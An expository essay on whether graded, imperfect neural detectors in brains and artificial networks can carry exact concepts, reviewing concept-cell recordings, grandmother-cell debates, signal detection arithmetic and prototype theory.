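# Can Imprecise Neural Detectors Carry Precise Concepts? Graded and Exact Category Selectivity in Brains and Artificial Networks

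## What it means for a detector to be selective for a category

Brains and artificial neural networks both contain parts that respond more to one category than to others, such as neurons that fire to faces or units in an image-sorting program that become active for lamps. Researchers call such a part a detector. A detector can be a single neuron, an artificial unit, a feature that a network has learned or a whole population of neurons or units, if people take its activity as a sign that something belongs to a category. Detectors usually respond in degrees, miss some members of their category and respond to some things outside it. Yet some concepts, such as "odd number", seem to have exact meanings, and philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether an exact meaning could be based on such detectors.

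A cell in the visual cortex might fire strongly to most dogs, weakly to foxes, and not at all to some dogs, such as a hairless one or a Pekinese curled up asleep. One could interpret the same firing as meaning "dog" exactly and sometimes being wrong, or as meaning something looser, such as "rather dog-like", and never being wrong.

Some real neurons resemble this imaginary cell. Shimizu, Katakami and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in category information processing between areas TEO and TE*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, while three macaques looked at pictures of 260 dogs and 260 cats. After the monkeys had learned to tell the two animals apart for a reward, 20 of 341 neurons in area TE, the forward part of that cortex, responded only to dogs, 17 only to cats and 160 to both. Here, "only to dogs" means that a neuron's firing changed reliably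 for at least one dog picture and for no cat picture. Such a neuron may not have responded to the other 259 dogs, and the study did not test whether it responded to similar animals, such as foxes.

### Exact and graded selectivity

A detector is exactly selective for a category if it responds to every member and to nothing else, so one threshold on its activity separates members from non-members without error. Its selectivity is graded if it responds more to some things than to others and no such threshold exists. The dog cell's selectivity is graded because the cell responds to foxes but not to some dogs.

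A unit can be exactly selective for a category and still respond more strongly to some members than to others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, use a criterion they call localist selectivity, under which every member of the category must activate the unit more than any non-member does. A cell that fired 20 to 60 spikes for every dog, depending on the breed, and never more than 5 for anything else would meet this criterion. They also score each unit by the share of members that activate it more than every non-member does, so a score of 1 is exact selectivity. The non-member that activates the unit most, which for the dog cell might be a fox, therefore sets the level that members must exceed. None of the hidden units they tested in image-classifying networks came near a score of 1.

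Neuroscientists often summarise a detector by its tuning curve, a plot of its average response against some property of the stimulus. For a neuron in early visual cortex, the property might be the tilt of a line. For the dog cell, it would have to be something like resemblance to a typical dog. The average doesn't show how much the response varies, and a neuron rarely fires the same number of spikes each time it is shown the same picture. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, point out that this variation makes an intermediate firing rate ambiguous, since it may come from a weak stimulus on a trial with unusually high firing or a strong stimulus on a trial with unusually low firing. For neurons in primary visual cortex they use the Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. Suppose the dog cell follows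 the same distribution and averages 20 spikes for a Labrador and 8 for a fox. A count of 13 then has a probability of about 3% for either animal, so that count alone would give an observer almost no information about which animal was present. Counting for longer helps because the spread relative to the mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the mean count.

A neuron can be most informative away from the peak of its tuning curve. In a model neuron with little noise, Butts and Goldman found that the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak, where the curve is steep and a small change in the stimulus alters the firing rate a lot. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak. A label based on a cell's strongest response may therefore be a poor guide to which stimuli the cell is good at telling apart.

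A detector can also be selective for the wrong reason, which is why researchers test for invariance. A dog detector is invariant to lighting if, once we know whether a dog is in view, knowing the lighting doesn't help us predict the response. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that seems to respond to the ripeness of apples but may be responding to their redness. An experimenter who uses only a variety that reddens as it ripens can't tell the difference, so the test should include apples that stay green when ripe. Likewise, if every dog in the picture set stood on grass, the dog cell might be responding to the grass. The best-known neurons with high invariance are concept cells, found in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. A concept cell responds to different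 pictures of a particular person, place or thing, and also to its name. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that an observer can work out from these cells' firing which person is on the screen, but generally not which photograph.

### Hits, false alarms and rare categories

Given a threshold for what counts as a response, a detector's hit rate (also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of the category's members that activate it, and its false alarm rate is the share of non-members that do. Specificity is one minus the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of activating items that belong to the category, so it depends on how common the category is as well as on the detector.

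Suppose that 1 item in 1,000 is a dog, and that the cell has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 4%. Among 100,000 items there are 100 dogs, and 95 of them activate the cell. So do 4% of the 99,900 other items, which makes 3,996. The cell has responded 4,091 times, and on 95 of those occasions there was a dog: a precision of about 2.3%. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

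precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If half the items are dogs, as in the macaque experiment, the same cell reaches 96%, although the cell itself has not changed. Measures that leave out the base rate do not reflect this difference. For example, Gale and colleagues use informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and it is 0.91 for this cell in both settings.

Tests with small picture sets also can't rule out a low false alarm rate. If a dog-detecting neuron stays silent for all 260 cats, its true false alarm rate for cats could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. If that rate applied to all non-dogs, and 1 item in 1,000 were a dog, the neuron's precision would be about 8% even with a hit rate of 95%.

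Pohl and colleagues define "sensitivity" and "specificity" differently from medical testers, and warn readers not to confuse the two senses. Their definitions use entropy, *H*, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and mutual information, *I*(*s*;*r*), which is how much knowing either the feature *s* or the response *r* reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), the proportion of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), the proportion of the response's variability that the feature explains. With dogs at 1 in 1,000, the cell with 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity in the medical sense scores 0.36 for sensitivity and 0.017 for specificity. The presence of a dog therefore explains less than 2% of the variability in the cell's response.

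A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the cell would also miss more dogs. In the standard model from signal detection theory, which *Beyond detection rate* sets out, responses with and without the signal form two overlapping distributions along one scale, and the threshold is a point on that scale. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, the dog cell's rates imply that their centres are about 3.4 standard deviations apart. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold, again for 100 dogs among 100,000 items.

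| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Dogs missed | False alarms | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 99.6% | 22.6% | fewer than 1 | about 22,600 | 0.4% |
| Original | 95% | 4% | 5 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 74% | 0.3% | 26 | about 300 | 20% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 36% | 0.009% | 64 | about 9 | 80% |

At the highest setting, most activations are correct, but the cell misses nearly two-thirds of dogs. No setting removes both kinds of error, because the distributions overlap. Reducing both at once requires less noise or better evidence, either of which would reduce the overlap.

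### Graded, inaccurate and vague

Discussions of such cells often conflate three claims: that a response is graded, that a system discriminates imperfectly, and that the content of a representation, meaning what it is about, is vague. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

People can rate some members of a category as better examples than others even when they think the category is sharply defined. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how good an example various items were of loose categories, such as fruit and vehicle, and sharp ones, such as odd number and even number. The ratings were graded for both. They then asked new subjects whether membership was a matter of degree. These subjects judged "odd number" to be well defined but still gave graded ratings. Someone who finds 3 a better example of an odd number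 than 447 can still sort every whole number correctly by its last digit.

Pohl and colleagues give a good example of imperfect discrimination alone. Someone who knows little about trees may take a tree for a beech, and will often be wrong. The person's judgment is yes or no, and the tree either is or isn't a beech, but the person can't tell which. An experimenter can also make a category boundary exact by setting a rule. In *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE*, Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues (2018) blended pictures of cats and dogs in steps of 10% and rewarded monkeys according to whether a blend was more or less than 50% dog. Under that rule, a 60% blend counts as a dog even if a monkey has trouble seeing it as one.

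A category can be vague even when responses are all-or-none and discrimination is perfect. Suppose a tailor measures every customer's height to the millimetre, never errs, and must write either "tall" or "not tall" on a card. "Tall" is still vague. As Hampton (2007) observes in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, there is arguably no precise height at which a person becomes tall, and more accurate measurement would not reveal one.

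Hampton also shows how a single graded quantity can underlie a yes-or-no category. In his threshold model, similarity to a prototype drives both typicality and membership, but membership levels off once similarity is high enough. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but both are fully birds. The model closely fitted earlier judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. A cell that fires more to a Labrador than to a Pekinese could therefore be tracking typicality, with a later stage applying the threshold. The model alone does not establish that the category is exact, since its membership curve still slopes near the threshold, leaving borderline cases. But the dog cell's graded response and its poor discrimination in places are not enough to show that its content is vague.

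### The state, the content and the extension

A burst of 20 spikes is a state of the cell, with a size, a time and a place. Its content, if it has any, is what it is about, such as "dog". The concept's extension is the set of things it correctly applies to, which here is every dog, including the hairless ones that don't make the cell fire. A property of one of these three need not be a property of the others. Noise in the spikes need not make their content imprecise, just as smudged ink can spell "seven" without making the number less definite.

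The set of things that activate the cell is also distinct from the extension. If the two had to match, the cell could never be wrong. But if they can differ, we need to explain why a cell that responds to both dogs and foxes means "dog", which makes its response to a fox an error, and not "dog or fox". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Even a perfect match would not settle what the cell represents, because different contents can share an extension. Suppose every creature with a heart also has kidneys. A detector exactly selective for creatures with hearts would then be exactly selective for creatures with kidneys too, and its responses could not show which of the two it represented.

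### Where the disagreement lies

Four positions compete over what detectors of this kind can mean:

- Single neurons stand for single concepts. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, defends this view and cites the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers in its support.
- Neural codes and concepts are both graded, so a response that rises by degrees suits the concept it serves. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* reports graded tuning of this sort in concept cells.
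- A state gets its meaning from its function or its causes, whatever the shape of its response profile.
- No physical response, however selective, can fix an exact meaning.

The disagreement is partly empirical. The view that single cells encode concepts requires neurons with nearly exact selectivity, so recordings can count against it. Views based on function or cause are compatible with almost any recording, because a cell that misses some dogs may, on these views, still have the function of indicating dogs. How the rest of the brain uses the signal matters more to them. Pohl and colleagues call this property functionality and would test it by altering the activity directly and observing what changes downstream.

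Another part is about how much the imprecision of single cells matters. Many imprecise neurons together might detect a category more precisely than any one of them can, and how much more precisely is largely a mathematical question. The answer is relevant to whether a brain could detect dogs without error. It does not affect the argument that no physical response fixes an exact meaning, which is meant to hold even if detection is perfect. Number concepts are the hardest case for the graded view, because every whole number is either odd or not, while some animals may be borderline cases of dogs.

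## The view that single cells stand for single concepts

The idea that each concept might have its own cells grew out of early research on vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular tilt, and proposed that each stage of vision combines signals from the stage before. In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this hierarchy to cells for faces, animals and objects, arguing that people notice these rather than lines and corners. He expected "single units in the highest levels" of each sensory system to represent familiar perceptions, and called them gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge. He also cited patients who could no longer recognise one kind of thing after brain damage, and suggested that they had lost the area containing the units for it.

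The name that stuck came from a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told students at MIT about an imaginary neurosurgeon who removed every cell that represented a patient's mother, erased the patient's concept of her, and then moved on to grandmothers. "Grandmother cell" became shorthand for an idea that no serious scientist would hold. In the same year Charles Gross and colleagues reported a neuron in a macaque's temporal cortex that responded selectively to hands. Gross later recalled being nervous about calling it a "hand cell", according to Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*

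In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a more moderate view, that a small group of neurons represents each percept. He compared the group to a college of cardinals. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues) quotes him as writing that few neurons are active at the upper levels of the hierarchy, and that "each of these says a lot when it is active".

### What a grandmother cell would be

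In the lone-cell version of the idea, exactly one neuron represents your grandmother. Nobody defends this version, and even Lettvin's surgeon had to remove several thousand cells. If only one neuron represented her, its death would erase your concept of her, and a researcher would be unlikely to find it among the billion or so neurons of the medial temporal lobe. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the best-known recordings, joked in Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* that if he had found the only cell for a concept, he should quit science and start gambling.

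On the redundant-cell version, many neurons represent your grandmother and none of them represents anything else. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers comes closest to defending this. In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), his examples of things that might have dedicated cells include words, objects and simple concepts such as "dog". In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he counts himself among "a few oddballs" who take the hypothesis seriously, and complains that critics attack a version nobody holds. He proposes dedicated cells only for familiar categories. Such a cell may respond weakly to similar things, as long as firing above some threshold identifies the category. If the threshold always identifies the category correctly, the cell is exactly selective.

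Bowers also answers the objection that a brain has too few neurons to give one to every tulip a person might see. Someone who can't tell one particular tulip from others needs only a cell for tulips in general. How that tulip looks in detail could depend on other cells active at lower levels of the visual system.

On the assembly version, many neurons respond to your grandmother, but each also responds to some other things, often related ones. Quian Quiroga holds this view and told Quanta Magazine he is "very against" calling the cells he studies grandmother cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe partly overlapping assemblies, in which a cell for one person may start firing to a second person after you meet both at an event. One of their cells responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T and to his written name. It also responded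 to Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in *Rocky* films. The cell was therefore not exactly selective for either Mr. T or actors from *Rocky*.

Part of the confusion arises because researchers often fail to distinguish sparseness from selectivity, as Bowers and colleagues warn. A code is sparse if few neurons respond to any one thing, and a neuron is selective if it responds to few things. If 1% of neurons respond to each of 20,000 concepts, the code is sparse, but the average neuron responds to 200 concepts.

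Only the lone-cell and redundant-cell versions require single neurons to be exactly selective. An assembly cell narrows down what the person is looking at or thinking about, but other cells are needed to identify it exactly. Evidence for assemblies therefore doesn't show that one cell can carry an exact concept.

### The recordings of 2005

The evidence that revived the debate came from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had placed electrodes in their medial temporal lobes to find where the seizures began. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons through the same electrodes while the patients looked at pictures (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005).

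In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing whose picture had produced a response. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. A response counted if firing between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared exceeded the baseline average by at least five standard deviations and included at least two spikes.

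The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were multi-units, small groups of neurons whose spikes they could not separate. Of all the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Of these 132 units, 51 responded to different views of the same thing, which was a particular person for 38 units, a landmark for 6, an animal for 5 and a food for 2.

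To decide which units belonged among the 51, the researchers varied a threshold on each unit's responses and plotted its hit rate against its false alarm rate. The area under the curve is the chance that a random picture of the preferred person produces a stronger response than a random picture of anything else. An area of 0.5 means the unit does no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means perfect separation. A unit passed if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random groupings of the same pictures.

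The most famous neuron had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. It responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80, so a single threshold separated the two groups of pictures without error. However, the other 80 included pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which the analysis counted as non-members. If the category is "pictures with Aniston in them", the cell failed to respond to some of its members.

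Another neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. No set of lines and colours is common to all of these. A multi-unit in a third patient responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The response followed what the patient thought the building was, which fits the idea that these cells represent concepts. The response to the temple was a false alarm if the unit stands for the Sydney Opera House itself, but not if it stands for whatever this patient takes to be the Sydney Opera House.

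Most of the 51 units were less selective than the Aniston cell. Their median area was 0.94, so a typical unit responded more strongly to the non-preferred picture in about 6% of comparisons with a preferred one. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave these eight as one reason not to conclude that single neurons code uniquely for single things. They added that they had tested only a tiny fraction of the pictures a patient could be shown, and that finding effective ones so quickly suggests each cell responds to several.

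### Names, pronouns and memories

Eight of the 132 responsive units also responded to a person's written name and to no other name. Quian Quiroga's group extended the test to speech in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), using three pictures of each person or thing and its written and spoken names. A neuron in one patient responded to the pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to both forms of her name. According to a passage quoted by Roy, it also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. Another neuron responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the set. Some of these responses had formed within a day or two, which is faster than one would expect if each cell permanently stood for the same concept.

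Six presentations of each picture are too few to show whether a cell responds equally to different pictures of the same person. For *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Rey, Gori and colleagues therefore showed six patients every picture and name 30 times. Of 450 units, 35 responded to one or more people or things, for a total of 47 across the units. For 28% of those 47, the unit responded consistently to the pictures and to both the written and the spoken name. A decoder could tell from response strength which of the pictures that activated a unit the patient was seeing in only 7 of the 35 units. Responses were nearly all-or-none ("nearly binary", in the paper's words), unlike the graded responses typical of the visual cortex.

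This is some of the best evidence for the single-concept view, because the response of a cell that fires alike to every picture of a person seems to depend only on who the person is. But an all-or-none response can still cover more than one person, and seven of the 35 units responded to more than one. Rey and colleagues also reanalysed cells from *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, De Falco and colleagues, 2018) that responded to several people or things, usually associated ones. Among pairs of pictures that made a cell respond, only 14% differed reliably in response strength, even though the two pictures showed different people or things. For most pairs, then, the strength of the response would not reveal which of the two the patient was seeing, so the disjunction problem arises in real neurons.

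Responses to single presentations are also noisy. One hippocampal unit that responded to the actor Jackie Chan in every form averaged 14.2 spikes per second for him (standard deviation 5.7), against a baseline of 3.7 (standard deviation 3.9). If both rates followed bell curves, a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms would misclassify about 13% of presentations. Redundant cells could reduce that error if their noise were independent.

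The most recent large set of recordings comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They followed 1,415 units in 17 patients through the night. The morning before, each patient saw 100 to 150 pictures, six times each, and the researchers built a short illustrated story from up to twelve of the pictures that had produced responses. That evening they tested these pictures again, together with their written names, and the patients then learned the story.

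Of the 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 selective units. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name. Niediek and colleagues call only these 86 "concept cells".

When patients later told the story from memory, selective units in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more when the patients recalled the units' preferred items than when they recalled other items. The difference appeared in the five seconds before the picture returned to the screen, so nothing the patient could see explains it. During slow-wave sleep that night, cells for different concepts in the story fired together again, though not in the story's order.

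The recall result is good evidence that the cells respond to the thing itself, whether or not the patient is looking at it. The figure of 314 is weaker evidence of exactness than it looks, because the researchers had removed every unit that did not respond to exactly one picture, and the evening and next-morning tests used at most a dozen pictures. Each item also had only one picture, so the study tested whether a unit responded to an item's picture and name, but not whether it responded to different pictures of the same item.

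Pronouns provide a different test, since "she" can refer to different people in different sentences. Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, recorded from the hippocampus while patients read. Cells selective for a particular noun became active again at a later pronoun that referred to that noun. The shape of the pronoun can't explain this, so the cells seem to respond to who or what the text is about.

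Smells can also activate such cells. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, one neuron in the amygdala responded to the picture, smell and written name of a banana. Another, in the piriform cortex, which processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms but also to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets. These cells also vary in selectivity, from apparently narrow to clearly broader than one concept.

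Concept cells have been found in the medial temporal lobe, which is a problem for the view that they carry the meaning of a concept. Surgeons removed much of this region from both sides of the brain in a patient known as H.M. He could no longer form new memories, but he performed similarly to other people on tests of perception and general knowledge, apart from subtle deficits that researchers later attributed to damage beyond the region. If H.M. still knew what a dog was, these cells can't be the only basis of the concept.

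Arruda and Quian Quiroga accept this division of labour. They treat concept cells as building blocks for memories of events, and think general knowledge is stored mainly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, where it is spread across more neurons. Bowers could reply that equally selective cells exist in the neocortex, but there are few single-neuron recordings from the front of the human temporal lobe, the part of the neocortex most important for general knowledge.

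### Why overlapping patterns become ambiguous

Bowers also has a theoretical reason to expect highly selective cells. People can hold several things in mind at once. If each thing is a pattern spread over the same cells, the patterns may blend inseparably. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

In a group of four cells, Ann might activate cells 1 and 2, Bob 3 and 4, Cara 1 and 3, and Dan 2 and 4. Each person alone produces a unique pattern, but Ann and Bob together activate all four cells, and so do Cara and Dan. Adding up the strength of the activity doesn't distinguish the two pairs, because each cell receives one contribution in either case. If each person had a separate cell, every combination would produce a different pattern.

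Bowers and three colleagues tested the idea in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014). They trained a small recurrent network, whose units feed activity back to each other, to hold several words at once in a single set of units. Some units came to separate one letter or word perfectly from all the others. The network developed more of these localist units when it had to hold more words.

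Many researchers believe, contrary to this view, that the cortex needs distributed codes to deal with new items, because a new item can then share parts of its pattern with familiar ones. Bowers and colleagues tested this with a network of 200 hidden units, which lie between input and output, and an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 possible three-part words. The network received a list of up to nine words, one at a time, and had to repeat them in order.

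The researchers trained one version of the network on 30 words and another on 300, until each could recall lists of six familiar words about half the time. The first version failed badly on new words, while the second did very well. They then examined the hidden units and removed them one at a time to see how performance changed. Both analyses indicated that the network had learned localist codes when it succeeded with new words. This makes sense if units stand for letters, because a new word is a new combination of familiar letters.

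The argument gives good support to low overlap between patterns, but less to cells with only one meaning, because an assembly can avoid the catastrophe without any exactly selective cells. Suppose that each concept activates a random 10 out of 1,000 cells. Two concepts together activate at most 20, and the chance that all 10 cells of some third concept lie among those 20 is about 7 in 10¹⁹. A reader of the whole pattern could therefore identify both concepts almost every time, even though each cell would take part in about 200 concepts if there were 20,000 in total. This calculation assumes that there is no noise and that related concepts don't tend to share cells. Noise or shared cells would make errors more likely.

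Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier network by Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut also recalled lists of familiar letters with a distributed code, but nobody had tested whether that network could handle new items. Bowers and colleagues predicted that earlier networks that failed with new items would have distributed codes and those that succeeded would have localist ones, and their analyses confirmed this. But in their main simulations, each part of a word had its own input unit, which was either on or off, so the network received letters as exact categories from the start. A brain has to work out from light and sound whether something is a dog.

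### How many other things would activate the cell

A patient sees about 100 pictures in a session, so the session could miss an even higher rate of false alarms than the test with 260 cats could. A cell that stays silent for 80 unrelated pictures could still respond to up to 3.7% of them. This worry is realistic, because in a session the next day the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in the television series *Friends*.

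Critics often support this objection with an estimate that Waydo and colleagues published in 2006. They estimated that an average cell would respond to 50 to 150 "distinct representations", such as a person or a building, each of which could appear in any number of images. They made no estimate for the Aniston cell in particular. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) incorrectly reports the figure as an estimate that 50 to 150 other images would activate the Aniston cell.

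Their data covered 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They wanted to know the fraction *a* of all represented things to which a neuron responds. If a cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, then the probability density for *a* is

*f*(*a*) = (*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *s*) × *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*),

where C(*S*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* pictures from *S*. The density peaks at *s*/*S*, so for a cell that responded to 1 picture out of 100 the most likely value is 1%. Most cells responded to nothing, however, and an extended version of the method that took in all the cells of a session gave an average of 0.54%. Waydo and colleagues then borrowed an estimate that adults recognise 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, and 0.54% of that is roughly 50 to 150. The same percentage of a billion neurons gives about 5 million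 cells for a typical picture.

The calculation assumes that every response is yes or no, that pictures and neurons are independent, and that all neurons are equally selective. The last assumption fits the data poorly. At 0.54%, the model predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the researchers found about 8. Those 8 responded to about 16 pictures between them, so the responses were concentrated in fewer cells than the model predicts. Some cells are probably much less selective than average, and others may be much more so.

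The result also depends on the threshold for a response. Lowering it from five standard deviations to three raises the average to 1.2%, or about 120 to 360 things per cell. But Waydo and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds, because electrodes miss many neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and because patients saw familiar people and places, which are more likely to produce responses than unfamiliar ones.

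Their data still make it hard to believe that each cell responds to only one of the things a person knows. If each did, and a person knew 20,000 things, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures would yield about 0.2 responsive units on average. The actual figure was about 40 times higher, and the use of familiar pictures would have to account for the whole difference.

Waydo and colleagues offer another interpretation, which is more favorable to the single-concept view. The cells might belong to a memory system that tracks only a few hundred recent or familiar things. A cell might then be very selective among the things currently in memory, yet stand for something else later. If the memory system held about 470 things, including everything in the pictures, and each cell responded to only one, a session would produce about 8 responsive units, as the real sessions did. However, the responsive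 cells in the real sessions responded to an average of about two pictures each.

Gale, Martin and Bowers accept that nobody can show a patient every possible image, and reply that a small artificial network allows a complete test. They trained networks to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes, and then checked every hidden unit on every string. Usually up to 10% of the hidden units were exactly selective for a class. Units can therefore become exactly selective through training, without anyone designing them to be. (Units in networks trained on photographs have done much worse by the same standard.)

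Part of the explanation for this result is that every string in a class shared a block of 50 ones, while the rest of the string was random. When the researchers changed about 40% of that block to zeros, chosen at random for each string, the exactly selective units disappeared. These units formed only when the members of a class had enough in common for a single unit to detect. All odd numbers written in binary end in 1, but dogs may have no such shared feature.

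## The view that neural codes and concepts are both graded

Dogs may have no single feature in common that a cell could detect. Some researchers think the same is true of most everyday categories, and that exactly selective cells are therefore unnecessary. Concepts such as "dog" and "chair" have better and worse examples and unclear boundaries, so a detector that responds in degrees suits them. If a concept has no exact boundary, there is no need to explain how imprecise neurons could represent one.

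Truman and Kutas (2024), in *Flexible Conceptual Representations*, review evidence that the brain puts a concept together afresh each time a person uses it. A sentence about someone whose lips show that she has been eating cherries is likely to bring to mind the fruit's colour, while one about cherries rolling to the floor is more likely to bring to mind its shape. They cite research by Lawrence Barsalou in which people defined words such as "bird" twice, two weeks apart, and their two definitions overlapped by only about 66%. (This could just mean that people mention different facts about birds on different days, while applying the word to the same animals.) Truman and Kutas accept that speakers seem to need some stable, shared meaning, but they would ask how strongly and how often each piece of information becomes active rather than whether each concept has a fixed core.

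### Cells that respond to faces in degrees

The best-known neural evidence for this view comes from cells that respond to faces. Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, reviews recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, including 14 neurons that he and a colleague tested with 23 pictures of faces and 45 of other things. One neuron fired about 20 times a second with no picture, a little faster for some faces, and fastest for three faces in profile. Pictures without faces changed its firing little or not at all. Rolls concludes that a cell may respond only to faces but at graded rates, with a few faces producing high rates and more and more faces producing lower ones. The faces that produce the highest rates differ from cell to cell.

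Rolls measures how widely a cell spreads its firing across a set of pictures with a quantity he calls sparseness:

*a* = (mean rate)² / (mean of the squared rates).

Suppose a cell fires at 10, 5, 2 and 1 spikes per second to four pictures. Its mean rate is 4.5, which squares to 20.25. The squared rates are 100, 25, 4 and 1, which have a mean of 32.5, so *a* is 20.25 / 32.5, or about 0.62. For a cell that fires at 10, 0, 0 and 0, the calculation is 6.25 / 25, or 0.25. Sparser responses score lower, with scores ranging from 1/*S* for a cell that responds to only one of *S* pictures to 1 for a cell that responds equally to all of them.

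The 14 neurons had an average score of 0.65. A cell that responded to only one of the 68 pictures would have scored about 0.015, and none came close. Background firing explains part of the gap. If the cell with rates of 10, 0, 0 and 0 also had a background rate of 5, its rates would be 15, 5, 5 and 5, and its score would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. When Rolls subtracted the background rates, the average score fell to 0.33.

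These scores are good evidence against a cell for each individual face, but little evidence about whether a cell could be exactly selective for faces in general. A cell that fired at one fixed rate to all 23 faces and to nothing else would score 23/68, or 0.34, almost the same as the average Rolls found. A cell that did the same for 23 pictures chosen at random would get the same score. The evidence that responses are graded comes from the rates for individual pictures, and a cell with graded rates could still be exactly selective for faces.

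Rolls also grants that he can't exclude grandmother cells. At least ten times as many neurons responded to none of the 68 pictures, and some of them might respond to one thing the monkey wasn't shown. But he says that none of his studies, in several brain areas, has found such a cell, and that its score would lie far outside the continuous range he did find.

The graded rates carry information that a yes-or-no response would lose. In half a second, the neuron that preferred profiles provided an average of 0.55 bits about which of 20 faces the monkey was seeing, or about 13% of the roughly 4.3 bits needed to identify one if all were equally likely. It provided 2.2 bits about its best face, and some information about faces for which it fired unusually slowly. Rolls adds that a graded code spread over many cells helps an animal generalise, because similar faces produce similar patterns of activity.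 A code with a separate cell for each face would not show which faces were alike.

### Better examples and unclear members

The main evidence that concepts are graded comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In 1973 she asked people to rate items as examples of a category, from 1 for the best to 7 for the worst. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) lists some of her results for fruit, in which apples scored 1.3, strawberries 2.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. Such ratings also predict behaviour. People are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical items.

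Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for the source of these differences by asking people to list the properties of members of a category. Members with more of the commonly listed properties were more typical. This supports prototype theory, which says that a concept stores the properties its members tend to have, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. Laurence and Margolis give an example with six properties of birds, such as flying, singing and laying eggs, where each property adds 1 to the score if present and subtracts 1 if absent. A robin has all six and scores 6. People credit a chicken with only one, so it scores 1 − 5 = −4. If a mental process adds up such scores until they reach some threshold, it will get there sooner for a robin, which would explain the faster answers.

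Prototype theory also predicts unclear cases, whose scores lie close to the threshold. There are many of these, such as carpets, which may or may not be furniture. The Noba textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* describes a study by James Hampton in which people only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and only just excluded sponges and tomatoes from those categories. There was no obvious break between members and non-members. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, drew the same conclusion from a study in which 30 students decided whether items belonged to categories and 24 others rated how typical the items were. They suggested that natural categories are "fuzzy sets", to which things can belong to a degree.

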